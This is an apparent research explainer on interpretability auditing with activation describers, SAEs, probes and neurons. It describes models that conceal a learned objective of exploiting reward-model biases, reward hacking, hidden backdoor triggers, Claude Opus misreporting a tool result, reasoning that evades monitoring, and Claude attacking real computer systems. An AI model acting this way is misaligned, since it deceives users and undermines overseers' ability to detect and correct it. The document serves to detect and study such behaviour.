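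An agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigated the model. It could always talk to the model, and in some set-ups it also had an SAE, an autoencoder, a search tool for the training data, or several of these. To succeed, its report had to establish that the model knew about biases in reward models and was exploiting them, so noticing odd recipes was not enough. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports, using instructions that the researchers had adjusted until its grades matched their own on 22 reports.

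The results depended on what training data the agent could search:

| Training data available | SAE | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| None | No reliable help | The agent could find the cause |
| Everything | No reliable help | The agent succeeded more often |
| Only the first stage, with the invented documents | No reliable help | No benefit over search alone |

In a typical success without training data, the agent got the model to put chocolate in a recipe and then read descriptions of the model's activations, some of which mentioned "known reward model biases". The SAE had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward model biases in general. Earlier research had found that an SAE could reveal the objective if its training data included the invented documents. Here, both the SAE and the autoencoder were trained only on general text.

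The comparison isn't quite equal, though, because the autoencoder's describer started as a copy of the target model and had also learned about the Oxford study, while an SAE starts with no knowledge. If the describer could detect chocolate in an omelette from an activation, it could have added "known reward model biases" itself, as the describer in the broccoli example added "green". That inference would be correct in this audit, because the target had the same knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the target was using that knowledge when it wrote the recipe. A useful control would be to run the same autoencoder on activations from an ordinary Claude Haiku 3.5 writing about chocolate and check whether the descriptions still mention reward models.

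The autoencoder also had to be applied to the right layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one just before the model's midpoint, where earlier research had found a feature for these biases. The output from autoencoders two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth the researchers used in their main tests, included mentions of individual biases but not reward models. An auditor with an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose and would probably have to train several autoencoders.

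The autoencoder mainly helped the agent connect odd behaviours to a common cause. It didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the agent found.

Plain search worked very well when agents had only the first-stage data. They often searched for "reward model" and found the invented documents almost at once, and the autoencoder was, if anything, a distraction. Agents with all the training data did worse because they assumed the fault came from the later training and mostly searched that data. An auditor who has the training data should therefore search all of it before using an autoencoder. The autoencoder is most useful when the auditor doesn't have the data or when no single document reveals the objective.

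### When a simpler tool is enough

A probe is usually the better choice when someone already knows what to look for and has examples of it. It takes little enough compute to run on every token, which is impractical with an autoencoder. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026), a digest of research on LessWrong, probes can detect attempts to get around a model's safety training with a tiny fraction of the compute needed by a language model that reads the text. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use systems in which a probe makes the first check.

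Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes for reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. The probes run while the model is working, so they could catch the cheating as it happens.

Single neurons need even less preparation. Because a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, it can be used both as a detector and to steer the model. Shone and Dunlap, working in the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested this on open-weight models in November 2026. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons for a topic, based on the texts that most activate each neuron, its automated description, and what the J-lens shows about its output.

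The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages. They usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, so a trained classifier is still the better choice when labels are available. For steering, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. This seems quite good for something that needs no training or labels of its own, although choosing the neurons relied partly on descriptions written by a language model.

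Shone and Dunlap also compared each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Through fine-tuning, the models had acquired hidden triggers, broadly bad behaviour, or traits from another model's output. The comparison helped an auditor find these behaviours from the weights. In a second case study, they examined models that other researchers had trained to forget dangerous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the training methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and examining the neurons helped show how they hid it. An autoencoder would be awkward for this, since it describes one activation at a time, not the weights.

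### Using a description as a hypothesis

Descriptions seem most useful when a second method can test them. An automated check had already shown that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes ignored surprising results from tools, but nobody knew why. In one case, Opus reported 491 although a rigged code tool had returned 492. The instructions made this case look suspicious, because they described the tool's output as hidden from the user for security reasons while telling Opus to report results accurately.

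The descriptions suggested that Opus had relied on an answer it worked out before using the tool. This gave Fraser-Taliente and colleagues a specific hypothesis to check in an attribution graph of SAE features, and the graph supported it.

The graph would have been much harder to interpret without the hypothesis, since any output depends on many features. The graph is also an estimate, so a firmer test would be to suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 and see whether Opus then reports 492.

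Both methods read activations from the same model, so they are not completely independent, but they make different kinds of mistake. An SAE cannot make up a story about deception, though people may mislabel its features. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also compared descriptions with active SAE features more generally and found strong agreement. The descriptions were often more specific than the features, so the agreement mostly supports the descriptions' broad themes. Names, quotations and claims about motives still need a separate check.

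### Asking the model

The simplest alternative is to ask the model what it was doing. This requires no access to its internals, takes one short reply, and lets the model use the whole conversation. In an informal experiment, Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle could detect invented facts from the activation at a single token, but prompting the model directly also did very well. They acknowledge that an oracle may not be worth the added complexity for common tasks like this.

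Fraser-Taliente and colleagues considered asking Opus whether a conversation was a test, and gave two reasons to prefer descriptions. The first is that a question can prompt new reasoning. Opus may connect clues that it had not connected when it wrote its reply, and so report a suspicion it has only just formed. A describer working from a single activation has less room to do this, but it still has some.

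The second reason is honesty, since a model that is deceiving its users may also lie about it when asked. Training rewards the describer for preserving what is in the activation, so it may report something that the target would hide. This is the stronger reason, and it has some support from the hidden-objective audit, where the descriptions mentioned motives that the target had learned to conceal. The descriptions could still be false, because the describer starts as a copy of the model under suspicion and good reconstruction doesn't require true statements.

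A model may also be unable to put some things into words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of research by Gurnee and colleagues, reports that Claude can describe the representations that the J-lens finds when asked about them, but is less able to report its other representations. Direct questions would miss much of the rest even if the model answered honestly. Describers could have the same problem. For example, a model with a hidden trigger may be unable to state it, even when a method that examines the model's mechanisms can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues are unsure whether an autoencoder would detect such a trigger.

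Asking the model directly takes little effort, so it makes sense to do that first and treat the answer as one piece of evidence. If the answer conflicts with a description or a probe, that is a reason to investigate, although any of them could be wrong.

### A change of priorities

The companies that develop these methods now judge them more by whether they solve practical problems. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), members of Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that they had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and towards problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI.

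Anthropic's team has made a similar change. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey writes that the team used to focus mainly on breaking networks down into understandable parts and working out how they interact. It now gives more weight to research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main aims are to detect misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and to trace unwanted behaviour to its causes, though it also does some basic research.

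A model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's team therefore considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitoring that reads activations directly. The team has also spent much of its recent effort investigating incidents in which Claude attacked real computer systems, which often requires finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted or what in its context led it to act.
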